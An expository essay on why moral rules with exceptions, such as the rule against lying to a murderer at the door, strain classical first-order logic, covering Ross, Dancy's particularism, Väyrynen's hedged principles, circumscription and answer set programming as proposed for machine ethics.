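# Moral Rules with Exceptions: Why They Strain Classical First-Order Logic and How Answer Set Programming Represents Them

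## Moral rules, exceptions and logical consequence

Most moral rules that people teach their children seem to have exceptions. The usual example is the rule against lying. Suppose a friend is hiding in your house from a murderer, and the murderer asks you where the friend is. If you tell the truth, your friend will die, and if you say nothing, the murderer will guess. Many people think you should lie. Most of them also think that lying is wrong, and would still think so afterward.

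The case dates from the eighteenth century, when the French writer Benjamin Constant used it against Immanuel Kant's principle that lying is always wrong. Kant defended the principle in a short essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, which is among the most controversial writings in the history of philosophy, according to its entry in a Kant lexicon. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2007) moves the case to the Second World War, asking the reader to imagine living in occupied France and hiding a friend from the Gestapo.

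The case is awkward because "lying is wrong" looks true as a rule but mistaken as a verdict on this particular lie. One could give up the rule, or follow Kant and accept the verdict. It seems one could also keep the rule and deny that it settles every case. Someone who claims that every prime number is odd has to withdraw the claim when shown the number 2, but someone who thinks lying is wrong and then lies to the murderer doesn't seem to have to withdraw anything.

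Philosophers call a rule or an inference defeasible if it supports a conclusion that new information can overturn. Whether the wrongness of lying is defeasible is still an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists it among the central moral questions about lying. The view that it is defeasible can take more than one form. W. D. Ross held that a real duty can still give way to a weightier one, while moral particularists doubt that ethics depends much on general principles.

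### What follows from what

A logic is a theory of which conclusions follow from which premises, where the premises are the sentences one starts from and the conclusion is the sentence one draws. The standard one is classical first-order logic. It has a small artificial language, with names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and signs for "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some". In that language the flat rule against lying becomes:

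∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x))

This means "for every x, if x is a lie, then x is wrong". The universal quantifier, ∀, covers everything under discussion. The arrow is a minimal version of "if". A sentence with an arrow is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So one lie that isn't wrong makes the whole rule false, since the formula contains no qualifier such as "usually" or "other things being equal".

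Logicians define "follows" using interpretations. An interpretation fixes which objects the language is about and which of them each predicate applies to. For example, the objects might be just three acts: the lie to the murderer, a lie told to escape a debt, and a true remark about the weather. In one interpretation, "Lie" and "Wrong" both apply to the first two acts. The rule is true in this interpretation, so logicians call the interpretation a model of the rule. In another interpretation, "Lie" applies to the same two acts, but "Wrong" applies only to the lie about the debt. The rule is false in this interpretation, so the interpretation is not a model of it.

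A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises if it is true in every model of those premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives an equivalent definition, that an argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The rule above and the premise that what you told the murderer was a lie together imply that what you told the murderer was wrong, whether or not either premise is true. One can also derive consequences by proof, applying fixed rules of deduction step by step. In first-order logic, one can prove a conclusion from some premises exactly when it is true in all their models. The harder half of that result is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930.

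Now add a premise. The new premise may rule out some of the models that were left, but it can't bring any back. If the conclusion was true in all of the models before, it is true in all of those that remain. Hence nothing that anyone adds can remove a consequence. In symbols, with Σ and Σ′ for sets of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊨ for "has as a consequence":

If Σ ⊨ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ.

A logic with this property is called monotonic. Monotonicity is what we want in mathematics, because a theorem proved from the axioms stays proved however many facts are discovered later.

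Ordinary reasoning often lacks this property. In the textbook example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, people infer that Tweety flies when told only that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. They give up only that conclusion and, as *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* points out, still believe that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. A logic is non-monotonic if adding premises can remove a conclusion in this way.

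That is at least the shape of the lying case. You hear that someone deliberately told a falsehood, and you conclude that they did wrong. Then you hear who was at the door. You still think that lying is wrong, and you still think that this was a lie, but you no longer draw the conclusion. (The match may not be perfect. The penguin corrects a guess about a fact, whereas you might know every fact about the murderer from the start and still have to work out what to do.)

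Non-monotonic logics give up the classical guarantee that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. The conclusion of a defeasible argument holds only normally, or probably, given what one knows so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the subject back to Aristotle, who noticed that in practical life we use generalizations that hold only "for the most part". It also describes a 1949 talk in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that a claim to have a contract can fail even when everything in the standard definition of a contract is present, and that a judge has to rule on whatever facts the two parties present. Formal systems came later, mostly from artificial intelligence researchers in the late 1970s and early 1980s who wanted programs to reason from incomplete information.

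### Machine ethics and unstated exceptions

A child who learns not to lie also learns, mostly without anyone explaining it, when lying might be acceptable. A program that runs on explicit rules has only the rules someone wrote, so exceptions, which people rarely list for one another, become a practical problem in machine ethics.

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines procedures for judging and choosing actions morally. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) counts plain software as well as robots as machines. In *Machine Ethics*, an early statement of the field's aims, Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued that some machines will need to represent ethical principles explicitly. They also warned AI researchers that ethics looks easier than it is, because everybody makes ethical decisions every day. People can make such decisions without being able to state the procedure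 behind them precisely enough for a programmer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in a 2006 talk, quoted in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Some people in the field expect the effort to improve ethics itself, by forcing attention onto details that a theory can otherwise skip.

Ganascia gives an example of the problem. At a symposium in March 2006, researchers described their experience with "elves", programs that worked as personal secretaries by keeping diaries, finding rooms for meetings and organizing travel. The technology worked, but one elf telephoned its user at three in the morning to report that a ten o'clock flight would be late. If its instructions included something like "tell the user about delays", the call was correct, though no human secretary would have made it. Nobody had thought to add "but not in the middle of the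 night", because a human secretary wouldn't need to be told.

Professional codes of ethics have the same weakness on a larger scale. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) used online customer service chatbots as their test case in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. Customer service codes include requirements such as honesty and confidentiality, whose meaning depends on context, but they have no intermediate rules connecting these terms to an actual conversation. Someone has to supply that connection before a chatbot can use the codes.

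One current method builds exceptions into the format of the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses "SLEEC" (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which Townsend and colleagues devised. Each rule starts with a default of the form "when this happens, respond like that". Any number of "hedge clauses" may follow, each giving a condition under which a different response replaces the original. The rule for the friend in hiding might read, "When someone asks you a question, answer truthfully, unless the answer would get a person killed, in which case mislead the asker." The format makes it easy to add an exception, but the designer still has to think of it.

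### The argument for answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) represents a problem as a program made of logical rules. Software called a solver then finds the program's "answer sets", which are the solutions to the problem. Roughly, an answer set is a collection of statements that the rules support, given what the collection leaves out. ASP is non-monotonic because a rule can depend on the absence of some piece of information, so adding that information may invalidate an earlier conclusion.

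Ganascia proposed ASP as a language for moral rules in 2007, and Dyoub and colleagues were still making much the same case in 2020. Put as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. Moral rules tolerate exceptions.
2. Classical first-order logic handles rules with exceptions badly.
3. Answer set programming handles them well, and it has solvers that work.

Therefore, answer set programming is a suitable language for machine ethics.

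Both papers only briefly discuss the first premise, that ethical rules are default rules, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions. Ganascia writes that it is "common to say" this and cites the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen as someone who thinks so. Dyoub and colleagues call it a "common understanding". Ganascia recognizes that Kant would disagree, and does not take sides between those who base morality on general principles and those who base it on particular cases. He suggests that default rules could partly satisfy both sides. A program could keep a general prohibition on lying and still recommend the lie to the Gestapo, because telling the truth in that case would break other rules of duty.

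The second premise is less explicit in both papers, which give different reasons for it. Ganascia argues that ethical reasoning is a kind of common-sense reasoning, which works from general rules that accept exceptions, and that a non-monotonic logic is therefore the right tool. Dyoub and colleagues think it "hardly possible" for experts to write rules detailed enough to cover every situation, and conclude that deductive logic alone is insufficient.

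These complaints call for different remedies. If the problem is that classical logic never withdraws a conclusion, a logic that allows withdrawal should help. But changing the logic won't supply exceptions that nobody has thought of. Dyoub and colleagues therefore pair ASP with inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, so that a trainer's judgments on particular cases can fill in what the experts left out.

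For the third premise, Ganascia compares ASP with earlier non-monotonic systems. Several existed by 1980, but he considers most of the solvers built on them very inefficient. He says ASP can reproduce almost all of those systems, has a well-defined semantics (a precise account of what a program's rules mean) and comes with efficient solvers. He wrote his models of Aristotle's, Kant's and Constant's views on lying as ASP programs and ran them on the solver smodels. Dyoub and colleagues add that ASP programs are readable and easy to extend and maintain, which matters to them because they want a machine that can explain its decisions to the people it deals with.

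The conclusion covers two different tasks. Ganascia mostly has in mind the study of ethical theories. His companion article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, names two benefits: writing a theory as a program makes its assumptions explicit, and a solver can then work out the theory's consequences automatically, which allows a rigorous comparison with its rivals. He says he is not dealing directly with rules for robots, though he thinks the method could be useful there. Dyoub and colleagues want to build the chatbot. A language might work better for the first task than for the second, because a philosopher comparing Kant with Constant can type in that the man at the door is a murderer, while a chatbot would have to infer that kind of fact from what a customer writes.

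## What it means for a duty to hold all things considered

Most philosophers would probably accept that moral rules have exceptions, which is the first premise of the argument for answer set programming. But they mean different things by "exception", and classical logic can handle some of these kinds of exception.

### Ross and the broken promise

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought you would be justified in breaking the promise, and that neither of two simple theories explained this properly. In Kant's theory, as Ross read it, the duty to relieve distress never overrides the duty to keep a promise. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as we can. Their theory gives the right answer about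 the accident, but Ross thought it gave promises too little weight. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and doing something else would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom you promised nothing. On Moore's view, you have to break the promise. Ross thought the difference would have to be much bigger to justify breaking it.

His own explanation was that you have a duty to keep promises and a separate duty to relieve distress, and that in this case relieving distress is "more of a duty". He called both prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be your actual duty if it were of no other morally significant kind. Going to meet your friend keeps a promise, but it also leaves people lying in the road. Your actual duty, or what you ought to do all things considered, depends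 on all the morally significant kinds taken together.

Ross apologized for the phrase "prima facie duty" because it refers to something that isn't strictly a duty. "Prima facie" also suggests a first impression that may be mistaken, but he meant an objective fact about the situation. Many later writers say "pro tanto" ("to that extent") instead.

Ross compared moral principles to laws of nature. A force gives a body a tendency to move in a certain way, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. The law of gravitation has no exceptions, even though many objects don't fall. Similarly, he thought that a promise always counts in favor of keeping it. Exceptions arise only when one moves from what counts for and against an act to whether one ought to do it.

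Lying fits the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross thought a lie is prima facie wrong because it injures the person who hears it, and because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to express their real opinions. But he also thought you may lie to the murderer at the door, since the benefit far outweighs the harm.

But Ross had no formula for the weighing. He thought the principles of prima facie duty were as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, but a verdict about a particular act was only a probable opinion that nobody could deduce from them. He compared it to judging a poem, where no list of good and bad qualities tells you how beautiful the poem is overall. He answered the complaint that this leaves people without guidance by saying that Moore's followers are no better off, because they have no formula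 for comparing goods as different as knowledge and pleasure. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to supply a formula.

### What a broken promise leaves behind

If you miss the meeting to help the accident victims, you still recognize that you had promised. Ross says you will feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and will recognize a duty to make it up to your friend somehow. His theory explains both reactions by treating the promise as a real consideration throughout, even though a weightier one overrode it.

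Now suppose a man collecting for charity persuades you to promise him fifty dollars, and you then learn that the charity doesn't exist. You can keep your money. You don't owe him an apology or a smaller donation, and if you felt compunction, a friend would tell you not to. The promise never gave you a duty, so you have nothing to regret or make up for.

A record of only what you promised and what you did would be the same in these cases. Besides the apology, you can also tell them apart by making the promise more important. If your friend needed you to bring insulin, the promise might be weighty enough to keep you from stopping, but a promise to the swindler gains no force from being solemn.

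Leftover duties aren't perfect evidence that something outweighed a real duty. People feel bad about not doing many things they had no duty to do. One could also claim that the promise to your friend stopped binding you when the accident happened, and that a separate rule requires people to make amends whenever they fail to keep a promise. But that rule would have to exclude the swindler, so whoever wrote it would still have to distinguish the two cases.

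The test gives an awkward result for the most famous example, the murderer at the door. If the duty not to lie to him is real but outweighed, you should presumably feel some compunction toward him afterward, and perhaps owe him something. This seems wrong to many people. The murderer may be more like the swindler than like the friend you failed to meet.

### Four things "exception" can mean

The epistemologist John Pollock drew a similar distinction about reasons for belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you, so you believe that it is red. If the man who painted it tells you that it is white, you have a reason to believe that it is not red. Pollock called this a rebutting defeater, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If you learn instead that red lamps are lighting the room, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall's looking red is then very weak evidence that it is red,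 although the lamps are no evidence that it is white.

Pollock's distinction carries over to reasons for action, and with two further cases it gives four meanings of "exception":

1. Something outweighs the rule. You promised to meet your friend, and the accident victims need you more. This is rebutting defeat: a stronger reason supports the opposite conclusion.
2. The consideration stops counting. You promised the swindler fifty dollars, but a promise that someone extracts by fraud is no reason to pay. This is undercutting defeat. The fraud is a fact about the promise, and needn't be a reason for doing anything else with the money.
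3. The consideration reverses direction. That an act would give people pleasure is usually a reason to do it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's counterexample is an act that would please people who enjoy the suffering of others, where the pleasure is a reason against doing it.
4. The rule was short for a longer one. Parents tell children not to take other people's things. If your neighbor lets you borrow her umbrella, you haven't found a case in which something outweighs this rule. It was about taking things without permission all along, and nobody bothered to mention that.

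A reason that has reversed is easy to mistake for one that has been outweighed. Suppose two floggings are equally painful, but one is private and the other takes place before a crowd that enjoys it. If pleasure always counted in an act's favor, the public flogging would be slightly better, though still very bad. If the crowd's enjoyment makes it seem worse to you, you agree with Dancy that the pleasure here counts against the act.

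### Rules without exceptions

Absolutists hold that at least some moral rules have no exceptions. Kant's ban on lying is the best-known example, but a rule against torturing babies for fun is less contentious.

One attraction of absolute rules is that they make special pleading harder. Once a rule has exceptions, anyone who wants to break it can always find some difference between their own case and a plain case of duty. Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* and rejects absolute rules, admits that this is a genuine worry.

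Dancy's main objection to absolutism is that absolute rules can't conflict. Suppose a murderer comes to your door looking for his victim. If it is always wrong to lie and always wrong to let a murderer find his victim, then nothing you could say is permissible. If some option must be permissible, at least one of the rules is false. So an absolutist has to treat every apparent conflict of duties as a mistake about what the rules are, whereas most people think there really can be moral reasons on both sides. Absolutists can avoid conflicts by limiting their absolute rules to a few prohibitions on actions, since one can usually obey any number of those by doing nothing, or by having just one rule, as classical utilitarians do. Dancy thinks that arranging the rules to avoid conflict loses something real.

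Utilitarians can still agree that "don't lie" has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is a much better guide. For a utilitarian, "don't lie" is a guide, and it sometimes fails because the exceptionless standard behind it is about happiness.

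We also have some reason to distrust the feeling that a rule has no exceptions. Linguists call "Tigers have stripes" a generic, a general statement that is true even though some tigers don't have stripes. Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue that people endorse false universal moral rules because they mistake them for true generics. This would explain why some false absolute rules seem so convincing, but it wouldn't show that any particular absolute rule is false.

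Specificationists also believe in rules without exceptions, but they think the rules are longer than the ones people usually state. They argue that whenever a promise fails to give you a reason, something explains why, and one can put that explanation into the rule. A promise to do something immoral gives you no reason to do it, so the real reason for keeping a promise is that you promised and the act isn't immoral. A promise made under threat gives you no reason either, so the rule must add that nobody forced you. One can keep adding conditions until nobody can think of another counterexample.

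Dancy objects that the specificationist's expanded reason is no longer a reason. The fact that you promised counts in favor of paying. The fact that nobody forced you is an "enabling condition": without it the promise wouldn't have been a reason, but it doesn't itself count in favor of anything. Combining the two guarantees that there is a reason among the parts, but the whole isn't one. A related worry is that such long reasons would hardly ever recur.

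This seems right about what we ordinarily call a reason, but it doesn't show that the long rule is false or that nobody could write it down. Someone who only wants correct verdicts might not care whether each clause is a reason or an enabling condition.

### Particularism

Dancy's own view is particularism. He thinks its strongest defensible form allows that there may be some moral principles, but holds that moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them. He argues for it from the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or may be a reason against it.

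The argument begins with reasons outside morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action seem to work the same way. If an act is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy then asks why moral reasons should be any different. It would be strange if they followed a logic of their own, since nobody can say with much confidence which reasons are moral.

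Dancy disagrees here with Ross, who thought that having made a promise always counts in favor of keeping it. Suppose you promise not to keep your next three promises, and then you make a promise. It isn't obvious that you now have any reason to keep it. Dancy thinks even virtues can fail to count, since it might be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that every consideration has a fixed moral value. They are weaker evidence against the idea that morality depends on principles, because the variation might itself follow principles. Kant's view is arguably an example. On one reading, he thought that making someone happy counts in favor of an act when the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. This view is holist about happiness, but it includes a rule for when happiness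 counts. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". His critics respond that this depends on what moral properties are, which holism doesn't settle.

The philosopher Selim Berker has a different objection. Particularists say that reasons "count in favor" of acts, but on his reading they must also deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. He thinks this leaves "counting in favor" as a metaphor that nobody can explain.

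One can also be a particularist about some reasons and not others. Garrett Cullity defends a weak particularism of this kind in Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*. One of his examples of a reason that doesn't vary is inflicting suffering on other people for your own enjoyment, which always counts against an act.

### Principles with hedges

Pekka Väyrynen, whom Ganascia cites in support of the premise, accepts holism but still thinks that moral reasons depend on principles. *Particularism and Default Reasons* (Väyrynen 2004) describes "hedged" principles, which have three parts. The first links a consideration, such as having promised to pay, to an act, such as paying. The second is a set of conditions under which the link holds, for instance that nobody manipulated you into promising. The third is a "normative basis", the value that explains both the link and its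 conditions.

The normative basis keeps the hedges from being an arbitrary list. Perhaps promises matter because fidelity is a virtue, or because promising is a useful practice. Either way, nothing of value depends on keeping promises people were manipulated into making, so manipulation cancels the reason to pay. Having made the promise on a Tuesday doesn't cancel it. Väyrynen admits that manipulation can take indefinitely many forms. He thinks one can still give an informative account of the conditions, though it needn't be a finite list.

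He is wary of calling such reasons "default" reasons, and prefers "defeasible". He imagines a Nasty World, in which people are so deceitful that they normally get promises out of one another by manipulation. An honest promise there would still give you a reason to keep it, but nobody who knew what the place was like could hear that you had promised something and presume that you had a reason to do it. So even if a promise is a reason unless something undermines it, people aren't always entitled to assume that nothing has. This matters for Ganascia's proposal, because a program that treats every promise as binding unless it has information to the contrary relies on that assumption. Justifying the assumption requires knowing something about the people whose promises the program will handle, in addition to the moral principle.

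Lance and Little (2004) defend a similar view in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context*. They take "lying is wrong" to mean that lying is wrong under privileged conditions. Conditions may not be privileged when a murderer is at the door, or in a game where deceiving the other players is part of the fun. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain an unspoken "and that's it". If an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes this one. Holton's version fits the accident victims better than the game, where lying can be acceptable even if no other principle supersedes the rule against it.

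### Which of these views need a defeasible logic

Absolutists don't need moral rules with exceptions. The formula ∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x)) exactly expresses Kant's view of lying, and a utilitarian can write a single universal rule about maximizing happiness.

Specificationists don't need one either, at least in principle. If E₁ to Eₙ are all the exceptions, they can write

∀x (Lie(x) ∧ ¬E₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬Eₙ(x) → Wrong(x))

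and reason classically from there. They would need to finish the list, and to find out in each case that none of the exceptions holds. Someone who has to act before finding that out might still want a defeasible logic, but only because of missing facts.

In Ross's theory, "Every act of keeping a promise is prima facie right" is an ordinary universal statement that first-order logic can express easily. But the step from a prima facie duty to a verdict about what you ought to do is defeasible. Your promise to meet your friend supports the conclusion that you ought to go. After the accident, that conclusion no longer follows, although you still made the promise. A defeasible logic can represent this step if someone supplies the weights, and John Horty has developed a formal theory of reasons along these lines. Ross thought that weighing duties required judgment and that no principle could do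 it.

A defeasible logic is most directly useful to people who think moral principles have hedges, because it lets them keep a rule short and still withdraw its conclusion when an exception applies. Väyrynen notes that reasoning from generics, unlike first-order logic, is non-monotonic.

The choice between Ross's view and hedges may not affect the verdicts much. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks models both views in the same defeasible framework, using the example of a dinner promise and a drowning child. In the weighted model, the duty to save the child outweighs the promise, while in the hedged model, the rule about promises has a clause that switches it off when a child needs help. Knoks proved that the weighted model is equivalent to a fragment of the hedged one. Still, a program that also had to determine when an apology is due would need to distinguish hedges that stand for a weightier duty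 from those that stand for something like fraud.

Philosophers who study reasoning have had trouble with the same distinction. On the "Reasoning View", a reason to do something is a premise from which one could soundly reason to doing it. Your promise to your friend is still a reason after the accident, but it would be a mistake to reason from it to driving on. Jonathan Way, and Sam Asarnow in *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning*, each try to solve this by allowing the reasoning to be defeasible. *Reasons and Defeasible Reasoning* (Brunero 2022) argues that Way's version works for outweighed reasons but not for disabled ones (such as the promise to the swindler), that Asarnow's has the opposite problem, and that a third version can handle both. The difficulty is that requiring a reason to be a premise of undefeated reasoning rules out the promise to your friend, while requiring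 only that the reasoning would be good if nothing defeated it counts the promise to the swindler as a reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brunero as working out principles of defeasible reasoning implicit in Dancy's program. Markos Valaris, however, argues that the formality of defeasible logic misses the deeper point of particularism. Dancy denies that general rules guide practical reasoning. If he is right, a defeasible logic could describe how some reasons defeat others or stop applying in a case we already understand, but a programmer could not rely on moral rules written in advance to settle the next case.

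## Why first-order logic has trouble with rules that have exceptions

The second premise of the argument for answer set programming is that classical first-order logic handles rules with exceptions badly. Anyone can test this by writing down two rules and finding a case that falls under both:

∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x))
∀x (Saves(x) → ¬Wrong(x))

The first means that every lie is wrong, and the second that no act that saves an innocent person is wrong. Let a be your lie to the murderer, and add the facts Lie(a) and Saves(a). The first rule and Lie(a) imply Wrong(a). The second rule and Saves(a) imply ¬Wrong(a). So these four sentences, which each look reasonable alone, together imply a contradiction.

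In classical logic, any sentence Q follows from a contradiction, for example "It is wrong to talk about the weather".

1. Wrong(a), from the first rule.
2. Wrong(a) ∨ Q, from line 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either half is.
3. ¬Wrong(a), from the second rule.
4. Q, from lines 2 and 3, because one half of the "or" sentence has to be true and line 3 rules out the first half.

The definition of consequence gives the same result. No interpretation makes all four original sentences true, so none makes them all true and Q false.

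The two rules are consistent until we add the fact that some lie saves an innocent person. They have many models, but in all of them no lie saves an innocent person. This is already odd, because it means we can prove a claim about what happens in the world from two rules about right and wrong.

Using "ought" in place of "wrong" doesn't help much. Maranhão (2006), in *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?*, describes a doctor who ought to tell a patient the truth about his illness and ought to do everything possible to cure him, when the truth would set back the patient's recovery. The doctor therefore ought to tell him and ought not to tell him. These two obligations aren't a formal contradiction by themselves, but they become one if we add the principle that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it, and then every statement follows again.

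### Why more information doesn't help

The natural response is that learning about the friend should cancel the verdict on the lie. Monotonicity prevents this, and the proof takes two lines:

Suppose Σ ⊨ φ, and let M be any model of Σ ∪ Σ′. Every sentence in Σ is true in M, so φ is also true in M. Hence Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ.

The proof doesn't depend on what the sentences are about or how they're worded, so choosing better predicates won't get around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, new information can never "undo" a classical inference. If the flat rule and Lie(a) imply Wrong(a), they still imply it when you add that the lie saved your friend, just as they do when you add an irrelevant fact, such as the color of the front door.

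A first-order version of the rule therefore cannot treat being a lie as enough to make an act wrong. Concluding that a particular lie is wrong then requires another premise, which is hard to obtain.

### Listing the exceptions

The specificationist's repair is to put the exceptions into the rule:

∀x (Lie(x) ∧ ¬Saves(x) ∧ ¬Game(x) → Wrong(x))

Game(x) means that x is a bluff in a game where the players expect bluffing. The lie to the murderer no longer causes a contradiction, because Saves(a) makes the rule's condition false, so Wrong(a) doesn't follow. A sentence like this may be enough for a parking regulation with three exemptions.

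It is hard to list every exception to the rule against lying. You may perhaps lie to keep a surprise party secret, or to a burglar about where the silver is, or to a woman with dementia who asks when her dead husband is coming home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with scientific laws that hold only "other things being equal". To state such a law without exceptions, you would have to list every condition that might matter, including some that nobody has encountered and perhaps some that nobody can imagine.

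Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this problem when writing programs that reason about actions. To conclude that you can cross a river by canoe, you would have to know that the canoe has no hole in it, that nobody has stolen the paddle, and so on indefinitely. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked on such programs in the 1960s, called this the qualification problem. They needed a way to presume that an action will succeed once it meets a short list of requirements. According to Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, rules with exceptions helped drive research on non-monotonic reasoning, as did the "frame problem" of working out what an event leaves unchanged.

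Adding an exception also means rewriting existing rules. Suppose you want to allow lies about surprise parties. If you only add a rule that these lies aren't wrong, the old rule still implies that they are, and the contradiction comes back. You have to change the old rule, as well as any rules about promises and secrets that the exception affects. The rule "no act that saves an innocent person is wrong" also needs its own list of exceptions, since one way to save an innocent person is to kill another.

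Probably the most serious problem is that even with a complete list of exceptions, you can't apply the rule until you have ruled out each one. Let b be an ordinary lie that someone tells to escape a debt. If all you know is Lie(b), then Wrong(b) doesn't follow, because the premises have a model in which b saves a life. To derive Wrong(b), you have to add ¬Saves(b), ¬Game(b) and the negation of every other exception. People rarely reason this way. When you hear that a man lied to his creditor that the check was in the mail, you don't first establish that nobody's life depended on the lie.

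We rely on silence in this way all the time. An airline's timetable tells you that there is no noon flight by not listing one, and a reader of McCarthy's puzzle about crossing a river by canoe assumes that there is no bridge. In first-order logic, the absence of a sentence from the premises implies nothing. One can add a sentence that closes the list, such as

∀x (Saves(x) → x = a)

which means that your lie to the murderer is the only act that saves an innocent person. Together with b ≠ a, this implies ¬Saves(b). But it is a further claim about the world that someone has to write, and has to delete when a second life-saving lie turns up, since otherwise the premises become contradictory. (Translations of answer set programs into classical formulas use closing sentences of this general kind, which have to change when the program does.)

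### Marking some cases as abnormal

Rewriting the rule for every exception is avoidable. One can use a single predicate, Ab for "abnormal", to stand for all the exceptions:

∀x (Lie(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Wrong(x))
∀x (Saves(x) → Ab(x))

You can now allow for surprise parties by adding a sentence meaning that lies about them are abnormal, without having to change anything else.

But take the lie about the debt again. To derive Wrong(b) from Lie(b), you need ¬Ab(b), and nothing in the premises implies it. They give conditions that make a case abnormal and none that make a case normal. Here is an interpretation in which the only object is b:

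- Lie applies to b.
- Saves applies to nothing.
- Ab applies to b.
- Wrong applies to nothing.

The first rule is true in this interpretation because b is abnormal, and the second is true because b saves nobody. So this is a model of both rules and Lie(b) in which Wrong(b) is false. The lie is abnormal for no reason in this model, but a classical consequence must be true in every model, so Wrong(b) does not follow from the rules and Lie(b).

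Declaring that a lie is abnormal only if it saves someone would exclude this model. But it would also close the list of exceptions again, and it would leave another model, in which b saves someone.

McCarthy's solution, which he called circumscription, was to discard models with more abnormality than the premises require. The premises also have a model in which Ab applies to nothing and Wrong applies to b. This model has less abnormality than the one above, so we discard the one above. In all the models we keep, b is wrong. If we add Saves(b) to the premises, every model makes b abnormal. We then can't discard the models in which b isn't wrong, so the conclusion that b is wrong no longer follows.

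This is the behavior we wanted, but it isn't classical consequence. The proof of monotonicity fails at its second line. A model of the larger set of premises is still a model of the smaller set, but it may not be one of the smaller set's least abnormal models, so φ may be false in it. Circumscription also draws a factual conclusion. Before we add the premise that b saves a life, it discards every model in which b does, and so concludes that b doesn't save one.

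Someone still has to decide how many abnormality predicates to use. If "lies are wrong" and "people who lie owe an explanation afterward" share one, then any lie that is an exception to the first rule is also an exception to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the equivalent problem for birds. If Tweety can't fly, we have no reason to doubt that Tweety lays eggs, but we do have some reason to doubt that Tweety has the strong forelimb muscles that birds normally have. If each rule has its own predicate, we can still conclude that Tweety lays eggs, but we also conclude that Tweety has strong forelimb muscles, despite that reason for doubt. Which exceptions go together depends on facts about birds, or about lies, that the predicates don't supply.

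### Treating reasons as objects

Ross's theory suggests keeping the rules free of exceptions and putting all the difficulty into the weighing. First-order logic can talk about any objects we like, so let some of them be reasons. Against(r, x) means that r is a reason against the act x, For(r, x) means that r is a reason for it, and r > s means that r is weightier than s. Then "there is always a reason against lying" has no exceptions:

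∀x (Lie(x) → ∃r Against(r, x))

An act is wrong if some reason against it is weightier than every reason for it:

∀x (Wrong(x) ↔ ∃r (Against(r, x) ∧ ∀s (For(s, x) → r > s)))

(This compares only the weightiest reasons on each side. Adding up weights would take more mathematics, but would raise the same issue.)

Lying to the murderer no longer produces a contradiction. There is still a reason against lying, but saving the friend's life is a weightier reason for it. This fits Ross's view well.

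For the lie about the debt, suppose r₁ is that it cheats the creditor, r₂ is that the liar gets to keep the money, and r₁ > r₂. It seems that Wrong(b) should follow, but it doesn't. The premises have a model that contains another reason for the lie, weightier than r₁, that none of them mentions. Maybe the creditor was going to spend the money on a gun. To get the verdict, one has to declare the list of reasons complete:

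∀s (For(s, b) → s = r₂)

With this sentence, Wrong(b) does follow. If it later turns out that the creditor was going to buy a gun, adding this as a third reason contradicts the declaration, and someone has to remove the declaration by hand.

Declaring the list complete is an example of what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all prediction involves something like it. We presume that nothing from outside the situation we have in mind will interfere, and that factors are irrelevant unless we know otherwise, because we could never check them all in advance. Weighing reasons seems to need the same presumption, which may be part of why Ross thought verdicts about particular acts were only probable. In first-order logic, the presumption has to be a premise that stays until somebody removes it.

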